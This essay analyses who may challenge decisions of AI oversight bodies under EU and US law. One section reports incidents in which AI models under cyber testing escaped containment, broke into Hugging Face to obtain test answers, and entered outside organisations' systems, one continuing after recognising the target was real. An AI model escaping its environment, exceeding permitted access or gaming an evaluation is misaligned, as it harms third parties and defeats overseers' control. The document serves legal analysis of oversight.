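# Who should be able to contest the decisions of AI oversight bodies

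## What it means to contest a regulator's decision

A regulator is a public authority that applies rules to firms. It inspects them, demands documents, orders changes and imposes fines. In most legal systems, a firm can ask a court to overturn an order or fine against it. But many laws give the people the rules protect, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant or the customers in a leaked database, no way to challenge a regulator that was too soft or did nothing. Lawyers have long argued about this imbalance in environmental, competition and data protection law.

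The argument now extends to AI *oversight bodies*, the public authorities that supervise AI developers or AI systems. One example is a US state attorney general who enforces a state AI law. In the European Union, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act of 2024. These models can do many tasks, and firms can build them into many systems. The Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so the Commission formally takes the Office's decisions.

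### The basic terms

Suppose the AI Office fines a developer €20 million for failing to assess a model's risks. The developer is the *addressee*, meaning the firm or person to whom the regulator formally directs the decision. An *outsider* is anyone else who wants to contest it, such as a hospital that lost patient records because of the model and thinks the fine is too small. The hospital is also an *affected person*, meaning someone the conduct has harmed or put at risk. *Standing* is the legal entitlement to bring a particular challenge before a court or tribunal. The developer has standing to challenge its own fine, but a newspaper reader who merely dislikes the amount would almost certainly not.

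Challenges differ in how far the reviewing body may go. In a *merits appeal*, it may replace the regulator's decision with its own. A tribunal might decide, for example, that the right fine is €5 million and set it at that amount. In *judicial review*, a court checks only whether the regulator acted lawfully, gave reasons and followed a fair procedure. It might annul the fine because the Office never let the developer answer the accusations. This difference matters a lot to outsiders. A hospital that wins a judicial review of a refusal to investigate typically gets a fresh decision from the same regulator, which may refuse again with better reasons.

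*Inaction* is a regulator's failure or refusal to open, pursue or finish a case. For example, an employee sends the Office evidence that a developer faked its safety tests, and a year later nobody has looked at it. A *one-sided appeal right* lets the regulated firm contest a decision but not outsiders. Some legal systems fill part of this gap with organisations that sue on other people's behalf. A *public-interest group* is a non-profit that sues to advance a cause rather than over its own loss. A *public advocate* is an official body that represents the public before a regulator and, where the law allows, appeals against the regulator's decisions.

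Addressees have an advantage well before a case reaches court. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for AI Act fines, a developer that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to answer them in writing. It can also ask for the Commission's file, and the outside lawyers and technical experts it hires may read most of that file without redactions, though not the Commission's internal documents. The article on file access covers only the addressee.

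### Contesting a regulator and contesting an AI system

Much writing on "contestability" in AI concerns a person's right to challenge what an AI system decided about them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress now that AI systems filter job applicants and triage claims. An applicant rejected by a hiring program could use such a channel to make the employer reconsider. The employer has to answer, and the remedy is a new decision about one person.

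The same applicant could instead complain to the regulator that the program discriminates. If the regulator shelves the complaint and the applicant asks a court to make it reconsider, the applicant is contesting the oversight body's decision. Winning in court could change how the program treats thousands of people, or it could change nothing if the regulator then investigates properly and finds no breach.

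Part of Abiri's argument also applies to regulators. Abiri holds that people judge power by whether it comes with reasons they can follow and a credible review, and that accurate results alone will not make them accept it. A regulator that drops a case without explanation has this problem even when the decision was right.

### What an oversight body decides

Most of what an AI oversight body does falls into six kinds of decision. Who gains and who loses varies from case to case, but the usual pattern is as follows.

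| Decision | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to open a case | The developer under suspicion, and others with the same practices | Complainants, victims and people exposed to the risk |
| Closing a case | The developer, which escapes a fine | Victims who hoped to use a finding of breach in their own lawsuits |
| Accepting commitments | The developer, which usually avoids a finding of breach; the public, if the promises are good and come sooner than a fine would | Victims who wanted a finding; rivals that had already paid to comply |
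| Fining | Rivals that complied; the public, if the fine deters | The developer and its shareholders |
| Restricting a model | People exposed to its risks; competing developers | The developer, and every customer that built on the model |
| Issuing general guidance | Firms that wanted certainty, and whichever side the regulator's reading favours | Whichever side it disfavours |

A *commitments decision* closes a case by making the firm's own promises binding. Not all outsiders want more enforcement, as the row on restricting a model shows. A small company whose only product runs on a model that the Commission has just pulled from the market is also an outsider, and it would go to court to get the restriction lifted.

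Some of these decisions leave a much fuller record than others. The Commission "may" open proceedings, but the article on opening them contains no formal step for declining to, so a case that never opens may produce no document. Once proceedings are open, the Commission has to close them by a decision if it sees no grounds for a fine, and somebody can read that decision and perhaps contest it. If a complaint from a downstream provider (a firm that builds another company's model into its own product) set off the proceedings, that firm may give its views before the Commission closes them. The Commission can reopen a closed case if, among other things, the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly.

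Restriction, the harshest measure in the table, can come earliest. The Commission may order interim measures, up to keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. For this, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence.

Unlike a regulator's other decisions, guidance has no addressee. Developers and victims are both outsiders to it, and usually nobody can challenge it until the regulator applies it to someone. Lenient guidance is especially hard to challenge. If the Office published a narrow reading of its own powers, it would bring no cases beyond that reading, and no firm would have a reason to dispute it.

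### Two ways to be wrong

An oversight body can wrongly act (a false positive), by fining a developer that broke no rule or restricting a safe model. It can also wrongly fail to act (a false negative), by ignoring a real breach. Any regulator with limited evidence will make both errors, and changing the standard of proof to reduce one tends to increase the other.

If only the developers to whom a decision is addressed can appeal, review can introduce a bias in developers' favour. Suppose an oversight body investigates 100 suspected breaches, of which 50 are real. It fines 50 developers, 10 of them innocent, and drops the other 50 cases, 10 of which were real breaches, so it errs equally in both directions. Suppose also that the court hearing appeals never makes a mistake. The 10 innocent developers appeal and win, but nobody can challenge the 10 wrongly dropped cases, so they stand. Every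 remaining error now favours developers, although the regulator's original decisions had no such bias. Anyone who studies the court's judgments will also find ten examples of overreach and none of neglect, and may conclude that the regulator usually errs by overreaching.

The skew remains even though real courts make mistakes and guilty firms appeal as well as innocent ones. It also arises when the regulator does act, because a developer will not appeal a fine that was half what it should have been, or commitments that it wrote itself.

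None of this settles who should have standing. Legal systems treat a fine differently from a failure to fine partly because only the fine takes money from a named firm by force of law. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether regulators who face lawsuits from only one side become more timid, which is an empirical question.

### The summer 2026 incidents

The AI Office's first hard case concerns break-ins that happened while two developers were testing their own models. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face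 reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not yet know whose model the intruder had used.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype had been taking a test of hacking ability, with their tendency to refuse such work reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages, worked their way to a machine with a connection, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI still rated the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe.

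OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents, each with a different Claude model, in which the model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The models did not have to break out, because a misconfiguration at a testing partner had given them internet access, although Anthropic's prompts told them they had none. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

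The AI Office acquired its enforcement powers on 2 August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described a first round of questions to selected developers, whom the Commission did not name. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the Office and alert it to systemic risks, to discuss models escaping control. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. The Office's formal requests for information covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

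In the latest news, from 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For now there are no proceedings or preliminary findings, and so no addressee. If the Office dropped the matter now, the rules on closing decisions would not apply, because there would be no proceedings to close.

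### Does the AI Act reach a model under test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers this exemption decisive. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Euronews interview in which he called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. He also said the drafters never foresaw such escapes.

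An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view: the Office will not enforce the Act during testing as such, but the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory depends less on where the damage occurred, but anyone relying on it has to explain why a duty to assess risk applies within an activity that the Act exempts.

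The exemption fits OpenAI's internal prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype was never meant for release, so it is the clearer case of a model under development, and OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release". The company could answer that the version of Sol under test, with its refusals reduced, was not the one it sold.

Who can take this disagreement to court depends on what the Office does next. If it fines either company, that company can argue Scannell's reading in court. If it accepts Scannell's reading and takes no action, the exemption will become as wide as the lawyers say without any court having considered it, unless an outsider has standing to object.

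### Who has a stake in the outcome

OpenAI and Anthropic want to avoid fines, and probably care more about avoiding a precedent that would open their internal testing to inspection. Their interests partly conflict, though, because each would gain from a decision that treated the other's case as the worse one. Anthropic stresses in its account that OpenAI's models exploited a new flaw to get out while its own went through an open path, and it classes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own aims.

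The victims are less likely to oppose the developers than one might expect. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models for security work. Delangue may not want Brussels to fine OpenAI, let alone want to sue Brussels for failing to do so. Other victims learned of the break-ins only because the developer told them. Bot Mutiny describes only one lawsuit, in which a legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The suit contests the developer's conduct, and its result would not change the AI Office's choices.

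Rival developers have mixed motives. A heavy fine would hurt a competitor, but a broad reading of the Act would also cover their own test environments. Firms that build products on Claude or GPT models would mostly want to keep access to those models.

The public has an interest in preventing the next escape. According to Euronews, the panel's experts warned that leading developers are building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents may go unreported. Most of the people a worse incident would hurt have lost nothing so far, so a standing rule that requires a loss would exclude them.

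## Who can contest AI oversight decisions now

The EU amended the AI Act's enforcement rules in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's powers began, and no court has yet ruled on the amended rules. As written, they protect a developer about as well as EU competition law protects a company accused of running a cartel. Outsiders get much less protection, and the amount depends on who they are and whether their complaint is about a model or a system.

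A *model* is the trained network, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A *system* is a product that runs on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Office polices all general-purpose models, while national regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, police most systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, put the AI Office in sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore polices both ChatGPT and the models it runs on, but the complaint rules for the product differ from those for the models.

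### What the developer can do

The EU AI Act gives firms some general protections by applying Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, through Article 94 for models and Article 75d for systems. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the firm how to challenge it. Unless the matter is urgent, the authority must also hear the firm beforehand and give it at least ten working days to respond.

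Article 75d also gives providers of systems a right to see the Office's file, and the Commission is still settling the details. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft of 12 October that would give access only to a company's outside advisers. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would also each restart the five-year period the Office has to fine a provider, up to a maximum of ten years. That period runs from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission plans to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

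A company can go to court long before any fine. When the Office demands information about a system by formal decision, or inspects a company's premises, it must tell the company that the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. Outsiders have no similar decision to challenge at this stage.

Fines get the fullest review. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them, so companies can appeal on the merits. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the EU's General Court, which hears companies' cases first, raised BASF's fine in a cartel case by €54,000. The Court can raise a fine only if someone brings a case, and in practice that is the company that wants to pay less. For other decisions, such as an order restricting a model,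 the Court offers only judicial review.

### What a complainant can do

Anyone who has grounds to think that an AI system breaches the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant need not have suffered harm. In this respect the right is wider than the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), where a complaint has to concern the complainant's own data. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, still describes the Act's rights as limited compared with the GDPR's, and the difference shows in how complaints are handled. The authority must take a complaint "into account" in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require the authority to investigate or to explain a refusal.

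Complainants who use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the online form for systems under the AI Office, get a reference number, and the Office will tell them if the complaint falls outside its remit. The page does not commit the Office to reporting the outcome. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms an insider's report within seven working days and is to say within fourteen whether it is competent to deal with it. Employees, contractors and shareholders can also report anonymously, while complainants have to give their names.

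The tool rejects complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the obligations for models, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents and keep models secure. So the public has no formal right to complain about the part of the Act that comes closest to AI safety regulation. Anyone can still write to the Office, and the Office can act on its own initiative, but it has no obligation to the person who wrote.

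Downstream providers are the exception, as they may lodge a complaint about breaches of the model rules under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July, requires the firm to explain why it qualifies and to give enough information for an assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 162*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies the right as a way to support the Office's monitoring. That makes sense for some breaches, since a company that builds on a model will soon notice if the developer withholds technical documentation. But the company is not especially well placed to know whether the developer secured its test environment.

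Perhaps few firms will use the channel anyway. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the complaint is filed under the firm's own name, that the Commission keeps personal data from it for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused developer can read the file to defend itself. A start-up whose whole product runs on one supplier's model would need a serious grievance to accept those conditions.

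The European Commission's procedural regulation gives only the firm that complains a right to a hearing before the Commission closes the case. If the Commission opens a case over the summer 2026 break-ins on its own initiative, it will not have to hear any outsider before closing it.

When the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU institution for misusing AI, Article 100 of the EU AI Act requires it to associate complainants "closely with the proceedings". The Act has no such requirement for cases against companies, although lawmakers evidently knew how to write one.

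### What a public authority can do

Since July, a national authority has been able to ask the AI Office to act when it suspects a breach by a system under the Office's control. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons. Article 75(2a) requires the Office to take "utmost account" of the request and to reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If the Office goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome.

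This is the only place in the enforcement rules where an outsider can obtain reasons for inaction by a fixed date. A private complainant might benefit indirectly by persuading a national authority to make the request, but the reply goes to the national contact point, which has no stated duty to pass it on.

The four-month rule does not cover models. Under Article 88(2), national authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model developer when they need this for their own work, but the article sets no deadline for a reply. The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate. The AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, of any measures it takes, but the Act does not require the Commission to tell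 the panel why it took no action.

### Settlements

In cases about AI systems, the Office may accept commitments during proceedings and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen a case "upon request or on its own initiative", on much the same grounds as a model case. Article 75b does not specify who may make the request, so a consumer group that discovers a broken commitment could reasonably argue that it may. The Office must also publish the commitments and closing decisions in these cases, so the group would at least know what the company promised.

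The rules for models give outsiders less room to contest decisions. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make a developer's commitments binding without opening proceedings, during a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange that comes before it requests any measure. The downstream provider's right to a hearing applies only when the Commission closes proceedings, so on a plain reading the Commission could settle a systemic-risk case with a developer without hearing anyone else. A developer whose downstream customer objects would have good reason to settle early if the Commission were willing.

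### Going to the EU courts

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), not the complaint rules, determines whether an outsider can challenge the AI Office in court. It sets the general conditions for suing EU institutions.

Article 263 lets the EU courts annul a binding decision if someone challenges it within two months. National governments, the European Parliament and the Council need no stake in the matter. France could ask the Court to annul a decision closing a case against OpenAI even if no French company had suffered. Governments have seldom seemed eager for such fights with the Commission, but the legal route exists. A private party has to be the addressee or show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to it. (Some general rules require only direct concern, but a decision about one named developer will rarely count as a general rule.)

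*Direct concern* means roughly that the decision itself changes the person's legal position, without anyone else having to make a further choice. The test for *individual concern* comes from a case in which Plaumann, a German importer, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany cut its import duty on clementines. In 1963 the Court held that a decision individually concerns someone other than the addressee only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else just as the addressee is set apart. Plaumann failed because anybody could start importing clementines at any time.

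The Plaumann test shuts out almost everyone at risk from AI. In 2021 the Court turned away families from several countries who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. They had explained how warming would hurt each of them differently, but the Court held that this did not make them individually concerned. Someone who fears that the next escaped model will disable their hospital would be turned away for the same reason, and the test gets harder to meet as a danger threatens more people.

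Known victims have a better argument. The organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into form a closed group, since nobody can join it now, and the Court has sometimes accepted that membership of a closed group sets a person apart. They would still have to prove direct concern. If the Commission dropped the case, a victim could still sue OpenAI for damages, so the Commission could argue that its decision had not changed the victim's legal position. I expect that argument would defeat most victims, though a victim who had taken part in the procedure would be harder to dismiss.

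Downstream providers have an advantage in contesting decisions because they have rights to take part in the procedure. In 1977 the Court let Metro, a self-service wholesaler, challenge the Commission's approval of an electronics maker's distribution system. Competition law had entitled Metro to complain, and the Court reasoned that a firm with that right should be able to sue when the Commission does not grant its request. A downstream provider could make the same argument from its right to complain under Article 89(2) of the AI Act and, if its complaint led to proceedings, its right to a hearing. The Commission could reply that competition law has a formal procedure for rejecting complaints and the AI Act does not.

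If the Office simply does nothing, an outsider can turn to Article 265 TFEU, the action for failure to act. The outsider first has to call on the Commission formally to act. The Commission then has two months to define its position. If it stays silent, the outsider has two more months to sue. Two obstacles make this weaker than it sounds:

- A private party can complain only that the Commission failed to adopt a decision addressed to it, or one that would have concerned it directly and individually. The Plaumann test therefore returns.
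- A refusal counts as defining a position. Once the Commission writes back that it will not open a case, the failure to act is over, and the outsider has to seek annulment of the refusal under Article 263 instead.

Even an outsider with standing would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act, and the procedural regulation provides only that it "may" open proceedings. The outsider would probably get no more than a letter of refusal. Some complainants would still find that worth having, since a written refusal can embarrass a regulator in a way that silence cannot. A government is better placed here too, because the AI Office has a clear duty to answer the government's national authority within four months, and the government could use Article 265 if the Office missed that deadline.

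A complainant who cannot go to court can still turn to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend a change but cannot overturn a decision.

### The remedy that Parliament proposed

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that would have given outsiders more ways to contest decisions. One amendment would have created a right to an effective judicial remedy against a national supervisory authority. A person could have gone to court over a binding decision that concerned them, or if the authority did not handle their complaint or did not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months. The wording closely followed Article 78 of the GDPR, which a later section covers.

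The final Act kept a right to complain and dropped the right to sue. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, another part of the preamble, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights are harmed by the use of AI systems. This is true of many disputes with companies. A rejected job applicant can sue the employer for discrimination, and the Act lets approved consumer organisations bring collective actions against firms that break it, but neither kind of lawsuit obliges a regulator to open a case.

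The omission has a limited effect. Article 85 leaves other remedies intact, so a complainant can still sue a national authority where national administrative law allows it, which will vary among the 27 member states. Parliament's remedy was also aimed at national authorities, so it would not by itself have let anyone sue the AI Office over a model.

### The American state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office, so state attorneys general are the closest thing to an oversight body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed laws for these developers. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

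California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks. According to the Governor of California (2025), it also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations* reports that the attorney general enforces the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. No one else may sue for these penalties, but employees may sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger.

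New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act creates no private right to sue. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Outsiders could potentially challenge that office's decisions, because New Yorkers can ask a court to review a state agency's actions. But they normally have to show a harm different from that of the public at large, which would exclude much the same people as the EU's Plaumann test.

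*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53. When a statute doesn't specify whether private parties can sue, Illinois courts sometimes infer that right, but only if the plaintiff belongs to the class the statute protects and would otherwise lack an adequate remedy. Laws that protect the general public rarely meet that standard.

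If an attorney general does nothing, in practice no court will step in. A court can order an official to perform a duty that leaves no choice, but an attorney general can choose whether to sue. Federal law treats agencies similarly. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. Voters in all three states can remove an attorney general, but this check is slow, and AI would be one issue among dozens.

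Americans who dislike a regulator's inaction therefore tend to sue the company instead. Public officials can also choose which law to sue under. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. His two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the arguments novel and untested. District attorneys can also sue under the unfair competition law, as can private people who have lost money or property. So if Bonta had declined to act, others could have brought part of the same case, but nobody else could have sought SB 53's penalties.

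### What may change

Two days after that lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed much stronger powers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
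- cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours, down from 15 days, to report most safety incidents. By 26 November, Newsom wanted action on the bills within a month, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (2026).

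These powers would make California much more like the EU, because officials would make binding decisions and enforcement would no longer depend only on a lawyer filing suits. Standing would then matter more. A developer that received a shutdown order would surely go to court within hours, and its customers might follow. Nobody has an obvious way to contest a refusal to order a shutdown, or an independent tester's decision to pass a dangerous model. The governor's list of recommendations does not mention appeals.

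Congress has yet to agree on a federal framework, and two bills from 2025 would treat outsiders very differently. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with heavy daily penalties for refusing. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue developers over defective AI products, but it would give victims no say over a regulator. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

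### Who can contest what

The table shows who can contest each of the six kinds of decision from the previous section, as of December 2026. It leaves out national governments, which can challenge any binding decision of the AI Office. Where it describes an outsider's case as arguable, no court has settled the point.

| Decision | The developer | Outsiders in the EU | Outsiders in California and New York |
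|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to open a case | Has no reason to | Arguable for a downstream provider that complained; others can at most press for a reply | Nobody, if the attorney general declines to sue |
| Closing a case | Has no reason to | Arguable for a downstream provider whose complaint started the case; difficult for known victims; closed to the general public | Nobody, if the attorney general drops the suit |
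| Accepting commitments | Possible, but unlikely after offering them | As for closing, but with no guaranteed hearing in a model case | Nobody as of right, if the attorney general settles |
| Fining | Merits appeal | Nobody can ask for a higher fine | Nobody; a court sets the penalty, and only the parties can appeal |
| Restricting a model | Judicial review | Difficult for firms that built on the model; closed to most others | SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such power |
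| Issuing general guidance | Usually only once the Office applies it | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

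## The view that only the regulated firm should appeal

The rules in the previous section mostly treat a regulator's decision as a matter between the regulator and the firm it binds. Defenders of this approach start from the regulator's power to coerce the firm. If the AI Office fines a developer €20 million, officials take its money against its will, so a judge has to be able to check that they were entitled to. If the Office drops the case, it takes nothing from anybody. A hospital that wanted the fine is no worse off than before, they argue, because it would never have received the money.

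European human rights law supports much of this view. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a fine that Italy's competition regulator had imposed on the drug company Menarini. The judges treated the fine as criminal in substance, and accepted that a regulator could impose it because a court with full powers could review it afterwards. The European Court has also held that victims have no right to "private revenge", although it requires governments to investigate deaths properly.

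### Scalia's argument from the separation of powers

Antonin Scalia made the best-known case for this view in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element* (1983), when he was a federal appeals judge in Washington, three years before he joined the US Supreme Court. He described standing as the answer to a rude question, "What's it to you?", and thought that courts that stopped insisting on a good answer would end up running the government.

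In Scalia's account, courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority. Someone who is "the very object" of a legal requirement therefore always has standing. Someone who complains that an agency failed to impose a requirement on somebody else has lost only what every other citizen has lost, which is a government that obeys the law. Scalia thought that a complainant who cares more about this than other citizens do should try to persuade them rather than go to court.

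Scalia made an exception for people whom the failure harms more than everyone else, such as a worker in a factory where the safety agency has unlawfully waived the safety rules. The law must also have been meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company whose systems an escaped AI agent broke into could probably pass both tests. A rival developer that lost sales because it spent more on safety probably could not, and someone who fears the next escape would fail the first test. Scalia also doubted that Congress could grant standing over a harm that everybody shares, such as dirty air. His approach, like the EU's Plaumann test, would keep people from suing over a danger they share with everyone else. The next section covers the injury rules that American courts later built on these ideas.

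Scalia argued that judges should not try to protect the majority too, because "there is no reason to believe they will be any good at it". He described them as members of a highly educated class who prefer abstract principle to practical results and whom voters cannot remove. In his view, these qualities help a judge defend one person against the public, but not decide what the public needs. He wrote that law professors at Harvard and Yale liked the strict environmental enforcement that courts had imposed, while factory workers in Detroit and miners in West Virginia did not.

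Scalia accepted that some laws would go unenforced as a result, and he welcomed it. His example was the Sunday closing laws, which officials stopped enforcing long before legislatures repealed them. This is a good argument about laws that the public has outgrown, but it doesn't fit the AI Act very well, because the EU's legislators revised the Act in July 2026 and kept the safety duties. If the Office failed to enforce those duties now, it could hardly claim to be following a change in public opinion.

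### Why the Supreme Court left refusals alone

Two years after Scalia's essay, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) gave more practical reasons for the same result. Prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas had sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using drugs that it had never approved for executions. They argued that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA refused, and an appeals court ordered it to act. All nine justices voted to reverse that order, and eight of them agreed that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. They gave four main reasons:

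- An agency has to consider whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has the staff, and it can judge these things better than a court can.
- An agency that refuses to act generally does not use its coercive power over anybody's liberty or property.
- When an agency does act, the court has something definite to review.
- A refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which American law has long left to the executive.

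Congress can overturn the presumption by giving an agency guidelines to follow. In an earlier case, the Court had allowed review where a statute provided that the labour secretary "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about an election and sue if there was probable cause. The Commission has no such duty to act against a model's developer, so an American court would probably treat the AI Office like the FDA.

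The justices left open two situations, one in which an agency refuses to act only because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, and one in which it adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. The first matters for the summer 2026 break-ins, because the AI Office might drop them on the ground that the Act exempts testing. But an agency can easily avoid that kind of review by giving another reason for refusing. The FDA's commissioner had written that the agency's jurisdiction was unclear and that it would have declined to act anyway, and the Court decided the case on the second reason without settling jurisdiction.

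Lower courts have applied the presumption to regulators whose mistakes could be very serious. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes an appeals court that dismissed a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. The court found no usable standard in the Atomic Energy Act or the agency's rules, and rejected the claim that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. The privacy group EPIC met the same obstacle when it tried to make a regulator enforce a settlement with Google, as a later section explains.

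Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but objected to the presumption against review. He wanted courts to review refusals to enforce, while deferring to genuine choices about resources. The FDA would still have won under his approach, since the drugs affected only about 200 people and it had more urgent problems, but an agency that refused out of spite or gave a sham reason would lose. Marshall also rejected the comparison with prosecutors, because a prosecutor punishes something that has already happened, while someone who asks a regulator to enforce a safety rule is usually trying to prevent an injury. He added that, according to legal historians, prosecutors in England and America gained their wide discretion largely because private citizens could bring prosecutions too. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives private citizens a comparable power.

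Marshall's position seems stronger than the majority's for safety rules, since a court that checks only whether the regulator's reason is genuine does not choose which cases the regulator pursues. The majority's rule also leaves it unclear whether officials are legally free not to enforce, or only seem free because no court will check. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) points out that the Court has never clarified this. If courts are only declining to check, an official who ignores a clear breach may still be acting unlawfully, and legislators can object on that ground.

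### A small staff and the need for finality

Even deferential review takes up officials' time, and the AI Office has few officials to spare. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that was about to receive the new powers. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure from late September of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Perhaps many of the 38 joined other units, which might explain why these numbers don't add up neatly. The Czech business site AI Founders, in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, and expects selective enforcement based on complaints until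 the team grows.

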